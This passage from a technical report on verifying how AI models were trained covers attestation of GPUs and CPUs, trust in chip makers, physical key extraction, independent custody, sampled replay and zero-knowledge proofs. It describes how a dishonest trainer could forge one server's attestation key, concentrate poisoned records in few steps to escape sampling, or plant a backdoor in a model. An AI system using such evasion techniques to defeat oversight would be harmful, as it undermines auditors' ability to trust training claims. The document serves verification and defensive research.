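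Liu and Sharma note that statistical tests of a finished model's training data can usually establish only that the model did use something. With attestation, if signed records cover everything that a run read, a search of that data can also support a claim that something was absent. But the search has to account for the starting weights, because a model fine-tuned from someone else's weights may have learned a book during the earlier training. Text written by another model can also carry over material from a book that the new dataset does not contain.

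### Data created during training

In reinforcement learning, a trainer often cannot commit to the training data in advance because the model generates it during the run. The model produces answers, a grader scores them, and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely, so the answers at step 500 depend on the weights after step 499. The prototypes described here have not attested this kind of training, although VerifiableFL's records of each task would be a useful starting point.

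Answers written by the model are the easiest case. The verifier does not need a commitment to them if they follow from things that are already fixed:

1. The nodes hold the correct weights after step 499.
2. The measured program picks questions from a committed list and uses the weights to generate answers.
3. A measured grader scores the answers. If the grader is itself a model, the evidence includes the hash of its weights.
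4. The training program updates the weights, and the nodes hold the correct state after step 500.

The answers are intermediate results, like gradients, and the same induction covers them, even though the model chooses its words partly at random.

Trainers often generate the answers on separate servers with different software. The cluster manifest has to list those servers, and the verifier has to read their software too. The servers may also use weights that are a few steps old, so each batch of answers needs a label showing which version of the weights produced it.

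Chantasantitam and colleagues' tests show why a server should not hash its weights for every answer. PAL\*M can sign a record that connects a question, a model and its answer. For one question to Llama 3.1 8B, signing the record increased the time from 15 to 43 seconds, mostly because the software hashed the whole model. For a session of 50 questions, the time increased by about the same amount, from 227 to 256 seconds. In reinforcement learning, the weights may change every few minutes, so it would be better to deliver each new version over an attested channel than to hash it again.

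Models also learn to use tools during training. If the tool is a calculator or a code interpreter, the trainer can put it inside a CVM and include it in the measurements, but web search results come from outside. An encrypted connection lets the CVM verify which site a page came from, but a dishonest trainer could own that site, publish any text there, and have a fully attested program fetch it. The safest remedy is to give the model a fixed copy of the web pages, which the trainer can commit to before the run. Otherwise, the software should save every page it receives and record its hash, so that an auditor can read the pages later.

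Akkus and Rimac encountered a similar problem when they tried to certify where a computation took place. Their controller records the location the cloud provider reports, looks up the machine's IP address, and measures how long messages take to reach servers at known locations. A dishonest provider could distort the measurements by routing traffic through another country. The controller's signature shows that it received these answers, but they came from systems outside its control.

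Human ratings have the weakest connection to the hardware. In a common method, people choose the better of two answers, and the trainer uses their choices to teach the model. A CVM can record which answers the software displayed and which choice it received, but that record doesn't show whether a person read the answers, whether that person followed the instructions, or whether the trainer's staff entered the choice themselves.

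A trainer could still make false ratings harder to introduce. Each rater could sign their choices with a private key that the trainer does not hold, and a separate rating company could confirm which keys belong to its workers. The software could also record the hash of each batch of ratings in an outside append-only log before using the batch. The trainer then could not replace a batch after seeing its effect on the model without leaving a trace in the log. If the rating company cooperated, the trainer could still invent ratings before the software logged them, so the verifier has to decide whether that company is independent.

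## What the evidence asks us to trust in the hardware and its maker

A valid signature on an attestation report proves that the signer held a key certified by the chip maker. To conclude anything about a training run, the verifier also has to believe that the key never left the chip and that the chip works as its maker says. Nvidia vouches for 12 of the 13 reports from the example node with eight H100s, and Intel or AMD vouches for the other.

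### What the chip makers control

The verifier must trust Nvidia and the CPU maker for much the same things. The table gives an example of what a fault, a theft or a secret government order could allow for each thing trusted.

| What the verifier trusts | Fault | Theft | Government order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | A genuine chip reports protection that it does not provide | Stolen plans make flaws easier to find | The maker adds a hidden way in |
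| Key creation in the factory | Other people can guess a chip's key | The thief signs reports in the name of real chips | The maker hands over copies of keys |
| Closed firmware | The host can alter data in a chip that passes every check | With the signing key, the thief's own firmware loads as the maker's | The maker signs a special version |
| Certificate authority | It certifies the wrong key | The thief certifies chips that do not exist | It certifies keys for a government agency |
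| Reference values | The list approves firmware with a known hole | The thief adds altered firmware to the list | The maker adds the special version |
| Verification service | It passes a bad report | The thief signs false verdicts | It passes or fails a chosen trainer |
| Revocation | It misses a stolen key | The thief keeps a stolen key valid | The maker revokes an honest trainer's keys |

An outsider cannot watch the keys being created. According to Gu and colleagues, only one processor inside the GPU can read the identity key after Nvidia has burned it in, but that restriction doesn't rule out a copy kept by the factory's equipment. For the security chips in its switch trays, Nvidia describes a root authority, a second authority at headquarters and a separate issuing authority for each factory. If its GPUs use a similar arrangement, a thief who stole one factory's signing key could certify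 fake GPUs. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) notes that a CPU's maker knows either its attestation key or the secret from which that key is derived. A theft from the maker could therefore expose a server's key without anyone touching the server.

Nvidia's driver releases usually include new GPU firmware, so the verifier has to renew its trust in the firmware with every upgrade. If Nvidia signed firmware with a hidden function and listed its hash as approved, that firmware would pass every check.

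The verification service is the easiest of these dependencies to remove, since a verifier can check signatures with its own software. The verifier still needs current reference values and revocation data, and Intel's local verifier for GPU evidence fetches both from NVIDIA. NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes Trust Outpost, a product that keeps copies on the premises of customers who sign an agreement with NVIDIA. NVIDIA announced that from August 2025 it would require an access key for its online services and slow down requests without one. A verifier checking the example run's 125,952 GPU and switch reports would probably need such a key from NVIDIA, the maker of the chips being checked.

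Control over revocation also gives Nvidia power over honest trainers. If a certificate in a GPU's chain is revoked, Nvidia's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* advises the user to stop using the device or software and obtain a replacement. A government that wanted to discredit a foreign company's training runs could order Nvidia to revoke the certificates of the company's GPUs, so that their attestation reports would fail even though the chips could still compute.

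### China's dispute with Nvidia

In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a Hopper GPU designed for the Chinese market under American export rules. It cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips, and claims that Nvidia already had the technology to locate its chips and shut them down remotely. It published no technical evidence with the summons. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, and its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that building them in would help hackers.

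Attestation could not have settled this dispute, because a report from an H20 would have contained Nvidia's own signature on a hash of firmware that outsiders cannot read. Inspecting the chips would not have settled it either, since a hidden function might do nothing until it received a particular command.

A government that suspects Nvidia in this way has the same reason to reject the company's evidence about training. If Chinese officials believe that Washington could order Nvidia to certify false keys, they should not change their minds because of 136,448 valid signatures. An American regulator might accept the same evidence.

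### What an independent review could examine

Gu and colleagues, from IBM Research and Ohio State University, used a server with eight H100s and AMD processors. It did not support confidential computing on several GPUs at once, so they studied a single GPU assigned to a CVM.

| Part of the system | What the reviewers could do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's open-source drivers | Modify them and record their traffic with the GPU | Most bulk data and commands were encrypted |
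| Management commands | Decode 1,588 types | The commands were encrypted, but not the information used to keep track of them |
| GPU registers visible to the host | Read the whole 16 MB range | About 333,000 fields returned values without CC mode and 1,042 with it |
| GPU firmware | Infer its behaviour from messages and patents | They could not tell which internal processor produces the attestation report |
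| CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on the GPU | Observe its calls to an encryption library | Security unknown |
| Multi-GPU mode and TDISP | No tests | Discussion only |

Many of Gu and colleagues' findings concern leaked information, such as the size of a transfer, which hardly matters when the trainer is the suspect. The unprotected tracking information is more relevant because a hostile host might use it to repeat, reorder or drop management commands, which they call a partial loss of integrity. They also asked Nvidia to explain what the 1,042 readable fields are for, since no public document does. They reported all their findings to Nvidia's security team.

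The unknown result for CUDA is the most important gap for a verifier because CUDA handles the training text, the weights and the programs that the GPU runs. Gu and colleagues could see which keys it obtained, but they had to infer from the system's purpose how it probably used them. Large training runs also depend on the multi-GPU modes, which they could not test, and on Blackwell chips, which they did not have.

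Their review assumes that the manufacturer is honest and the host is hostile. Recording messages at the edge of the chip can reveal a mistake in the protocol, but it is a poor way to find anything Nvidia might have deliberately hidden inside.

### Physical attacks and the vendors' threat models

Nertney and Mandakolathur write that Nvidia aims to stop "basic" physical attacks on its system, such as placing a device on the PCIe or memory bus to read data, but that "sophisticated" physical attacks are out of scope. They do not say exactly how the two differ, but Gu and colleagues count opening the chip package to probe its memory as out of scope.

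Nvidia relies on the CPU to protect the server's main memory, but the CPU makers promise less than Nvidia's stated goal. Intel and AMD both treat attacks through a device on the memory bus as out of scope. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a 2026 survey, explains this as part of a trend towards choosing very low overhead in TEEs over resistance to physical attacks. The cloud company therefore has to guard the hardware.

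That suits a customer who rents a server, because the cloud company's reputation would suffer if an employee attacked a customer's machine. This deterrent is missing when the trainer owns its servers.

Researchers showed in 2025 that physical access is enough to defeat important CPU protections:

- Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) acknowledges that an attacker with physical access could learn protected memory contents on its 4th- and 5th-generation Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6 processors, and keeps such attacks out of scope.
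- AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) reports that physical access to a server's memory compromised the confidentiality of encrypted data, and says that AMD plans no mitigation.
- AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* says that a privileged attacker with access to the motherboard could compromise both the confidentiality and the integrity of a CVM, and again plans no mitigation.
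- AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* says that physical access could let an attacker run code on AMD's security processor, which AMD also considers outside its threat model, although it released fixes in December 2025 as an extra precaution.

AMD responds differently to software-only attacks. It released mitigations for the flaw described in its *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability*, which could let a malicious hypervisor corrupt a running CVM. A verifier can require that fix by rejecting reports from older firmware, but has no such option for flaws the maker does not intend to fix.

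A trainer gains little by reading its own data, but the processor also holds a signing key that must stay secret. Sakurai writes that Intel's SGX and TDX keep this key in main memory, so a successful physical attacker can extract it and forge reports. Preventing such attacks would require changing the processor's memory encryption, and Sakurai does not consider a robust hardware fix realistic in 2026.

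### One forged CPU identity in a cluster

The GPU cannot verify that the CPU's report is genuine. Intel says a GPU's TEE relies on the CPU's TEE to establish trust, and *C8s* (2026), a design for confidential clusters, calls the CPU the trust anchor.

Suppose a trainer has extracted the signing key of one of its 256 servers. The trainer can then produce a CPU report with the approved measurements while the server runs a different program. The server's eight GPUs and four switches still produce genuine reports, because their firmware is Nvidia's. Those 12 reports show that the GPUs were in the right mode, but the verifier no longer has reliable evidence of what program they ran.

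The cluster manifest does not expose the substitution. The forged report contains the hash of a public key, as the scheme requires, and the other 255 nodes accept that key and open encrypted channels to the server. Everything the server sends has a valid tag. It processes only 1/256 of the training text, but it can also change the partial sums it passes on from other nodes, and the induction then fails.

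If the server takes part in all 41 starts, the trainer needs 41 forged reports out of 136,448, or 0.03%. Checking a random sample of reports would not expose the forged ones, since their signatures are also valid.

The verifier can at least limit each stolen key to one server. The maker's certificate ties the key to a unique number for the CPU, which Sakurai calls the Chip ID, so the verifier would notice if the same identity appeared twice in a manifest. The trainer would need 256 keys to fake the whole cluster, but one is enough to plant a backdoor unless recomputing selected steps reveals the false results.

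### When a maker revokes a key years later

A downloader may check the evidence long after the run, when the chip makers know more about their old products. Suppose a trainer entered its reports in an outside append-only log in 2027, and the CPU maker revokes one server's key in 2031. Whether the old reports are still good evidence depends on why the key was revoked.

| What the verifier learns in 2031 | Value of the report from 2027 |
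|---|---|
| The owner retired the server | Unchanged |
| Someone copied the key in 2030 | Unchanged, because the log shows that the report is older |
| Someone copied the key on an unknown date | Doubtful |
| In 2027, physical access was already enough to extract keys from this type of CPU | Depends on who had custody of the server |

The log does not help if the trainer already had the key when it made the entry. The last row applies to much of the hardware that trainers use today, because the findings about Intel's and AMD's processors are public. A careful verifier would want custody records for these machines now, without waiting for anyone to revoke a key.

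Large runs are vulnerable to revocation because they depend on so many keys. At a single start, the example cluster has 3,328 devices that sign reports. Suppose, purely for illustration, that within five years the makers revoke one key in 10,000 because of thefts that nobody can date. The probability that at least one of the cluster's keys is revoked is 1 − 0.9999³³²⁸, or about 28%. Revoking a certificate higher in the chain would be worse, because it could affect every GPU from one factory.

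Evidence also gets harder to check as it ages, even when nothing has gone wrong. NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* lists expired certificates, for a device or for its reference values, as a cause of failed checks. A downloader who runs the ordinary tool on an old report may therefore get an error even though the report was valid when the GPU signed it. The downloader needs a tool that checks the report as of the date of its log entry, and separately checks it against what the makers have learned since.

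The trainer can prepare for this by archiving the makers' data during the run. Besides the certificates and reference values in the evidence package, it would save a signed reply from Nvidia's revocation service for each GPU. Nvidia's *API Documentation* describes the service as giving certificate status in real time, so a query made in 2031 could not replace one made in 2027. According to a manual by the certificate software company Nexus, such replies can contain three dates: when the status was known to be correct, when newer information will be available, and when the service signed the reply. The first date should be close to the date of the report.

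The reason for a revocation is also worth keeping. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists it, along with the expiry date, among the results of a check. A certificate that is only "on hold" produces a warning. For the CPUs, the archive should include the certificates, revocation lists and security-version data that Intel publishes for its processors, or AMD's equivalents. The whole archive needs an entry in the outside log, because otherwise the trainer could later assemble a more favourable archive.

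### Independent custody

If physical access is the problem, the most direct remedy is to have someone other than the trainer look after the machines. The verifier then needs to know that a report came from one of those machines. In Sakurai's TEE Anchor, an organisation signs a certificate containing the Chip ID of each CPU it manages, and the verifier compares the certified ID with the one in the attestation evidence. The extra check takes about five milliseconds.

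Sakurai's threat model excludes attackers who can reach the organisation's own machines. A trainer could therefore issue correct certificates for all its servers and still attack them. The scheme helps only if the signer is independent of the trainer and controls access to the hardware.

Several other schemes also identify who manages a machine or where it is:

| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Limit for a verifier of training |
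|---|---|---|
| AMD's VLEK | A cloud company registered with AMD | AMD intends it for cloud companies, not inspectors |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | An owner, cloud company or fleet manager | Intel processors only |
| Data Center Execution Assurance | The data-centre operator, using a TPM | The TPM adds another device to trust |
| Proof of Cloud | Several independent organisations | Registering a machine is costly |

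Intel's format comes closest to what an inspectorate could adopt on its own. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) allows someone other than the named owner to sign the statement, so an inspectorate could sign for machines that a trainer owns. The draft has no built-in way to revoke a statement. It recommends short lifetimes, which would suit a training run better than the five-year default in Intel's tool. The first release of the tool could only extract the machines' identities, according to Benny_Intel, a moderator on Intel's forum.

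Flashbots' *Mind The Gap* describes Data Center Execution Assurance as combining two roots of trust, one from the chip maker and one from the data-centre operator. Proof of Cloud relies less on any single operator. Its members may witness a machine in person or fit it with beacons that show tampering, and a majority must approve each new entry in a shared register.

All of these schemes fail if custody begins too late. A trainer could keep a new server for a month, extract its key and then deliver it to an independent data centre. The trainer could still use the key elsewhere to forge reports, which would carry the Chip ID of a machine that inspectors had just approved. Custody should therefore start before the trainer can touch the hardware, or the custodian should replace the keys on arrival. Sakurai mentions a reset function on Intel's platforms that might serve this purpose.

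Renting from a cloud company is the simplest form of independent custody, and it uses the hardware in the setting its makers designed it for. But some cloud companies have invested billions in the trainers they serve, so a verifier may also want inspectors.

### Seals and repairs

Tamper-evident enclosures could let a trainer keep the machines in its own building. An inspector would close each server with a seal that nobody can remove and replace without leaving a mark. The seal could also help provide the physical protection that the unencrypted NVLink connections in Hopper servers need anyway.

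A broken seal shows that someone opened the server, but not when. If an inspector finds one at the end of a 60-day run, the verifier has to doubt everything since the previous inspection. Weekly inspections would limit the period in doubt to a week of training.

Repairs complicate this, because large clusters have faults almost every day. A technician who opens a sealed server to replace a GPU has the same access as an attacker. The trainer could arrange for a witness at each repair, or remove the failed server for the rest of the run and replace it with a sealed spare. The second option requires more hardware but fewer witnessed visits.

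### Second vendors and open designs

Using two vendors does not necessarily give the verifier an independent check. In a node with an Intel CPU and Nvidia GPUs, each vendor vouches for a different part of the machine, so the evidence fails if either is wrong. Mixing Intel and AMD servers in one cluster could even weaken the evidence, because a trainer who could forge reports for one brand would need only one server of that brand.

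A real cross-check requires two vendors to vouch for the same fact. For example, a separate security chip, such as a TPM, could record the software that a server loads, and a verifier could compare that record with the CPU's. The trainer would then have to defeat both the chip and the CPU. Sakurai points out that TPMs have had weaknesses of their own, some of which do not require physical access, so a verifier should require the chip's record in addition to the CPU's, never in place of it.

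Open designs let outsiders look for hidden functions. Caliptra, for example, is a root-of-trust design that chip makers can build into their products, and its circuits and firmware are published. But reading a design doesn't prove that a factory followed it, and a GPU with an open root of trust could still have closed firmware everywhere else.

Caliptra can also reduce dependence on the factory. Under a draft specification from the Open Compute Project, an industry group for data-centre hardware, the device can derive an identity key from two secrets. The maker installs one, and the operator can program the other when the device arrives, so someone who stole only the factory's secret could not recreate the key. When the trainer is the suspect, the inspector should program the second secret, because otherwise the trainer would know it.

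The same draft describes how a second organisation can certify a device's key under its own root. The organisation has to trust the maker's certificates when it does this, but a later theft of the maker's root key would not affect verifiers who rely on the second root. Contributors from AMD, Nvidia, Google and Broadcom worked on the draft. It leaves revocation out of scope, and its section on confidential computing is still empty.

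Nvidia's current products may not allow this kind of outside certificate. In its documentation for networking equipment, Nvidia says it does not support third-party attestation certificates for the external security chips. An inspectorate could still keep its own signed list of approved GPUs and check each report against it. The list could exclude a fake GPU that Nvidia's authority had certified by mistake, but it could not reveal a hidden function in a genuine one.

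## Checking a run by recomputation or mathematical proof

A verifier who doubts the chip maker's signatures needs evidence that does not depend on them. Repeating the whole run would provide it, but would take as much computation as the run itself. To reduce the verifier's work, researchers have tried either repeating only a random sample of the run or having the trainer supply a mathematical proof that takes much less effort to check than the original computation.

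### Replaying a random sample of steps

The trainer first commits to the state of the run before and after every step. The verifier then picks steps at random. For each one, it loads the state from before the step, runs the code C on the same batch and compares the result with the committed state from after the step.

Suppose the verifier replays each step with probability *p*, and the trainer has falsified *k* steps. A false step escapes with probability 1 − *p*, and all of them escape with probability (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*. The verifier therefore catches at least one with probability

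1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*

| False steps | Caught when replaying 1% | Caught when replaying 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 10 | 10% | 65% |
| 50 | 39% | 99.5% |
| 100 | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 500 | 99.3% | Over 99.9% |

Replaying 1% of a 60-day run on the example cluster of 2,048 GPUs would take about 29,000 GPU-hours, or 14 hours on the whole cluster.

Sampling is much more likely to catch a trainer who cheats often than one who cheats once. *Trusting What You Cannot See* points out that a cheat's best strategy is therefore to concentrate the false work in as few places as possible. With a batch of about 1,000 records, a trainer can fit dozens of poisoned records into a single step, which a 1% sample of steps would miss 99% of the time. Even if ten steps were false, the verifier would have to replay 37% of the run to have a 99% chance of catching at least one.

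The formula assumes that the verifier selects each step independently and that the trainer cannot learn the selection before committing. Checking is safest after the run has ended, because checks made during the run might reveal how the verifier chooses steps.

The formula also assumes that a verifier can distinguish a false step from an honest one by replaying it. On the same type of GPU, deterministic software can reproduce a step bit for bit. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, put the slowdown at 1.6 to 8.2% for a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s, far less than the fivefold slowdown of Donaghy and colleagues' method, which also works across different hardware. A verifier with different hardware has to accept small differences, which grow with the number of steps in each replay.

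GPUs occasionally compute a wrong number without reporting an error. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite rates of about one such event per 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours, so the 60-day run would contain roughly 30 to 300 of them. If each spoiled a different step, a 1% replay of an honest run would find between zero and three mismatches. One mismatch therefore does not prove fraud, and a dishonest trainer could blame a false step on a faulty chip.

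### How Training Witnesses works

Saving the complete state at every step would take too much storage, since one checkpoint of a 70-billion-parameter model is 980 GB. Liu and Sharma avoid this by deciding on each replay while the old state is still at hand. Their software runs beside the training program and builds a chain of signed records:

1. The first record contains a nonce and hashes of the initial state and the update program, which is the compiled code for one training step. The software also measures the size of this program, because a trainer could otherwise hide training data inside it.
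2. Before each update, the software records a fingerprint of the weights, another of the optimiser's state, and hashes of the batch.
3. After the update, it records fingerprints of the new weights and the new optimiser state.
4. It derives a random number from a hash of these records. In the published tests, the number triggered a replay for 1% of updates. The trainer cannot know the number in advance, because it depends on the results of the update.
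5. For a replay, the software restores the old state and runs the committed update program on the same batch. It compares the weights' fingerprint and the complete optimiser state with the originals, and records the value of one randomly chosen weight.
6. It adds the hash of the previous record, signs the new one and replaces the signing key. Altering an old record would break the chain.

The verifier reads the chain once, which requires only one CPU core and little memory. It checks that the fingerprints of successive updates match, that every selected step has a successful replay, and that the published weights match a fingerprint in the chain.

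The weight fingerprint has to be quick to compute. For each weight matrix, the software multiplies the rows by a few fixed columns of random numbers and hashes the products. Suppose a row contains the weights 2, 5 and 1, and the only column contains 1, 2 and 3. The product is 2 × 1 + 5 × 2 + 1 × 3 = 15. Changing any one weight changes the product. Changing two can leave it the same, since the weights 4, 4 and 1 also give 15. In general, with *l* columns, a change that leaves the products the same must alter at least *l* + 1 weights in the row. (The real columns are at right angles to one another and have length one.)

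The columns are public, so a trainer might search for such a change. Liu and Sharma tried this on a model with 100 million parameters, and the fingerprint exposed every altered model in their published results. But their proof gives a weaker guarantee. If a false update left the fingerprint and the optimiser state correct, only the one recorded weight could expose it, so the chance of catching that update could be far below 1%. The simple formula applies to cheating that a replay is certain to detect.

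The batch hashes let a verifier search the run for a particular text. Besides hashing the whole batch, the software computes a short hash for every fixed-length stretch of tokens. Changing one word of a novel alters only the hashes of the stretches that contain it, so the rest still match, whereas in a Merkle tree with one hash per document, the novel would no longer match at all. However, anyone who can read these short hashes can also test guesses about a secret dataset.

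Liu and Sharma tested models from 100 million to 2.02 billion parameters on at most two GPUs. For the largest model, on two H100s, training took up to 19% longer and used up to 11% more GPU memory. Much of the extra time is spent copying the optimiser's state to CPU memory in case of a replay. In CC mode these copies would have to pass through the bounce buffer. For a 70-billion-parameter model split evenly over 2,048 GPUs, they would amount to only about 0.3 GB per GPU at each step.

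### Who protects the recording software

The recording software runs on the trainer's machine and holds the signing key. A trainer who extracted the key could sign an invented history. Liu and Sharma's security proofs assume that a cryptographic method, such as a virtual machine that proves its own execution, protects the software. The fast version they measured relies on obfuscation, which scrambles the code and hides the key inside it. They assume that the trainer cannot copy, change or imitate the obfuscated software.

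The evidence for this assumption is limited. Kimi K3, an AI model working as a coding agent, spent eight hours trying and failing to produce a false record that would pass. There was no professional security audit, and a trainer with a commercial motive could spend months trying.

A CVM could replace the obfuscation. The CPU would measure the recording software, and the signing key would stay in protected memory. But the software runs its replays on the trainer's GPU, and an ordinary GPU under the trainer's control could return the same false result twice. So either the GPU must also be in CC mode, or the CPU must do the replays.

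Restarts are another weak point, because a trainer that could abandon a run and try again could repeat it until no false step was selected for replay. Liu and Sharma therefore allow one attempt per nonce and treat an abandoned run as a failure. A cluster that restarts 40 times cannot follow that rule literally, but without it the trainer could fake a crash whenever the software selected a false step. One solution would be to record each selection in an outside log and require the replay from the last checkpoint after the restart.

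### Spot checks by a CPU TEE

*Towards TEE-Certified DP* describes a design in which the CPU repeats the work. The design is for differentially private training, which limits how much each record can influence the gradients and adds random noise, so that the model reveals little about any one person. The noise makes the model less accurate, which gives a trainer a reason to skip it.

At each step, an ordinary GPU sends the total of the gradients to the CPU's TEE. The TEE waits until it has this total before choosing at random, with 10% probability, whether to recompute it. The TEE adds the noise and updates the weights itself. The checks wait in a queue while training continues, and the TEE certifies the model only if all of them pass.

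In tests with GPT-2 and RoBERTa models on one GPU, this added 4.4 to 14.9% to the training time. Training entirely inside the CPU's TEE would have taken 8.0 to 9.2 times as long. Checking 10% of steps gives a 99.5% chance of catching at least one of 50 false steps. The paper treats fewer than 50 as tolerable because the attacks it tested gained little accuracy from them. That threshold is reasonable against a trainer who wants a more accurate model, but not against one who wants to plant a backdoor, which may take only a few steps.

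The CPU and GPU round differently, so the TEE has to tolerate small discrepancies, which a dishonest trainer could exploit to push the model slightly in a chosen direction at every step. The TEE therefore adds up the discrepancies and stops the run when the total passes a limit. For GPT-2, this keeps the total hidden influence across a run below that of about ten completely forged steps, with a 5% chance that the bound fails.

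*Trusting What You Cannot See* describes AFTUNE, a similar design for larger models. Ordinary GPUs fine-tune the model and hash the numbers that pass between groups of layers. A CPU TEE later recomputes selected blocks, each covering a few layers over a few steps, so it never has to hold the whole model.

| Model | Extra training time | Storage per 2,048 training examples | Time to check one block |
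|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 11 to 28% | 179 to 304 GB | 30 to 122 s |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18 to 36% | 131 to 201 GB | 21 to 76 s |

Larger blocks need less storage and slow training less, but they take longer to check and allow more rounding error to build up. Storage would be a serious problem for training from scratch. At the lowest rate for the 14-billion-parameter model, a run on 100 million examples would need about 8.7 million GB.

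CPU speed is the other limit. One step of the 70-billion-parameter model, with four million tokens, takes about 1.7 million trillion operations. A server whose CPUs performed 10 trillion operations a second would need almost two days to repeat it. Many servers could share the work, but GPUs that the verifier trusts would be more practical for models of this size.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

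A zero-knowledge proof shows a verifier that a computation was correct without revealing its secret inputs. A proof of training could establish that running a committed program on committed data and starting weights produced the published model. The verifier would have to trust only the cryptography and the software that checks the proof, not the trainer's hardware or any chip maker.

An old test for matrix multiplication, known as Freivalds' algorithm, shows how checking can be easier than computing. Suppose someone claims that *A* times *B* equals *C*:

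| Matrix | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| *A* | 1, 2 | 3, 4 |
| *B* | 5, 6 | 7, 8 |
| *C* | 19, 22 | 43, 50 |

The verifier picks a random vector, say (1, 2). Multiplying *B* by it gives (17, 23), and multiplying *A* by that gives (63, 143). Multiplying *C* by (1, 2) also gives (63, 143), so the claim passes. If the 22 in *C* had been 23, the last result would have been (65, 143). A false *C* can pass if the choice of vector is unlucky, but choosing the vector's entries from a very large set of numbers makes that extremely unlikely. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, the test takes about three million multiplications instead of a billion.

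The test needs exact arithmetic because floating-point rounding could make an honestly computed result fail. Most proof systems therefore convert the model to whole-number arithmetic. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues object that the proof then covers a different calculation from the one the GPUs performed.

Cost is the larger obstacle. Training adds a backward pass and a weight update to every step, and the trainer has to prove all of them. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, list the costs of earlier systems, including these:

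| System | Model | Parameters | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkPoT | Logistic regression | 1,000 | 10 minutes, after about an hour of preparation |
| ZKAudit | MobileNet v2, an image classifier | 3.5 million | 5.5 minutes per training step |
| Kaizen | VGG-11, an image classifier | 10.1 million | 14.7 minutes per training step |

The verifier can check a Kaizen proof in 130 milliseconds, but proving 100,000 steps one after another would take the trainer 2.8 years. Other methods may be much faster. Liu and Sharma cite a proving time of less than a second per update for zkDL on a model with 10 million parameters. If proving time grew in proportion to model size, each update of a model with 70 billion parameters could still take almost two hours to prove.

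Proofs have reached larger models only by covering less of the training. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, VeriLoRA can prove one step of LoRA fine-tuning, which changes only a small set of added weights, on a 13-billion-parameter model in about 250 seconds. Liang and colleagues also reach 13 billion parameters, proving the main operations in 131 seconds. In their method, the trainer commits to the finished weights, an auditor then chooses some text, and the proof shows how well the model predicts it. The proof does not cover how the model was trained, so a model trained on undeclared data could pass.

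Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose combining proofs with sampling so that even the largest models can be checked. The trainer would commit to intermediate results by hashing them throughout the run, and devices controlled by the auditor would record the traffic between servers. When challenged, the trainer would prove that randomly chosen numbers followed from the committed results, using proofs that reproduce the GPU's rounding. Checking 4,605 random entries of a matrix would almost certainly expose an error that affected at least 1% of the matrix's entries, but could easily miss a single false entry.

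They estimate that this would slow the training of a 405-billion-parameter model by 2 to 10%. Nobody has built the system, and they estimate that a working prototype would take about three years. They list 13 open problems, including how to prove the backward pass in the GPU's own arithmetic for a model with even a million parameters. The network devices could not observe NVLink traffic inside a server, so Protected PCIe's unencrypted links would remain a problem.

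### How the methods compare with attestation

| Method | Whom the verifier must trust | Largest demonstration | Cost to the trainer | Secrecy | Treatment of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU attestation | Chip makers and whoever guards the machines | Four GPUs in separate CVMs, sharing results ten times | 11 to 27% more time inside one server | Weights and data can stay secret | Commitment to the files, plus a measured program that reads them |
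| Training Witnesses | The obfuscated recording software | 2.02 billion parameters on two GPUs | Up to 19% more time | Data can stay secret, but short hashes allow guesses | Hashes of every batch and every short stretch of text |
| CPU TEE checking gradients | CPU maker and whoever guards the machine | GPT-2 and RoBERTa on one GPU | 4 to 15% more time | The verifier does not see the data | The TEE chooses the batches and reads those it checks |
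| CPU TEE checking blocks | CPU maker and whoever guards the machine | Fine-tuning a 14-billion-parameter model | 11 to 36% more time and much storage | The customer does not see the weights | The customer supplies the data |
| Zero-knowledge proof of training | Cryptography and the checking software | About 10 million parameters, or one LoRA step at 13 billion | Often minutes per step | Weights and data can stay secret | Commitment to the dataset |

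The percentages come from different models and machines, so small differences between them mean little. With any of these methods, the verifier still has to judge whether the training program is harmless and whether the data is what the trainer says it is.

Attestation is the only one of these methods that could affordably cover every step of a large run today. Zero-knowledge proofs would remove the need to trust the hardware, but they are still far too slow. Sampled replay is affordable and can supplement attestation.

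### Replaying parts of an attested run

A trainer who has extracted the CPU key of one server out of 256 can forge that server's reports to hide altered gradients. Inspecting more reports would not expose the changes, but a replay could, because it checks the gradients themselves.

Suppose the run saved 1,000 evenly spaced checkpoints, and the nodes signed each checkpoint's hash and recorded it in an outside log. After the run, the verifier picks ten of the intervals between checkpoints at random. For each interval, it loads the starting checkpoint, trains to the end of the interval with the declared code and data, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. If the server interfered in 100 intervals, the verifier has about a 65% chance of picking at least one of them. If it interfered in only one interval, the chance is 1%. If it interfered throughout the run, none of the ten results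 should match.

The trainer would need to store about 980,000 GB of checkpoints until the verifier had chosen which intervals to recompute. The verifier could use eight servers instead of 256 if each GPU did the work of 32 in turn and added the results in the original order. Recomputing ten intervals of a 60-day run would then take about 19 days.

A failed replay shows that something went wrong during the interval, but not on which node. Hashes of the gradients each node contributed would narrow the search. The verifier could also repeat the interval to rule out a fault in its own hardware.

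The same test would expose persistent tampering with NVLink traffic or a training program edited after boot. It would not expose a forged report from a server that computed everything correctly, but such a report would not make the claim about the weights false.

The hardware used for the replay determines how much the replay reduces the dependence on Nvidia. The same model of GPU can reproduce every bit, so even a tiny alteration would show, but a hidden function in the chip could make the same change both times. Another company's chips would avoid that risk, but the verifier would have to tolerate rounding differences, so a small enough alteration could go undetected.

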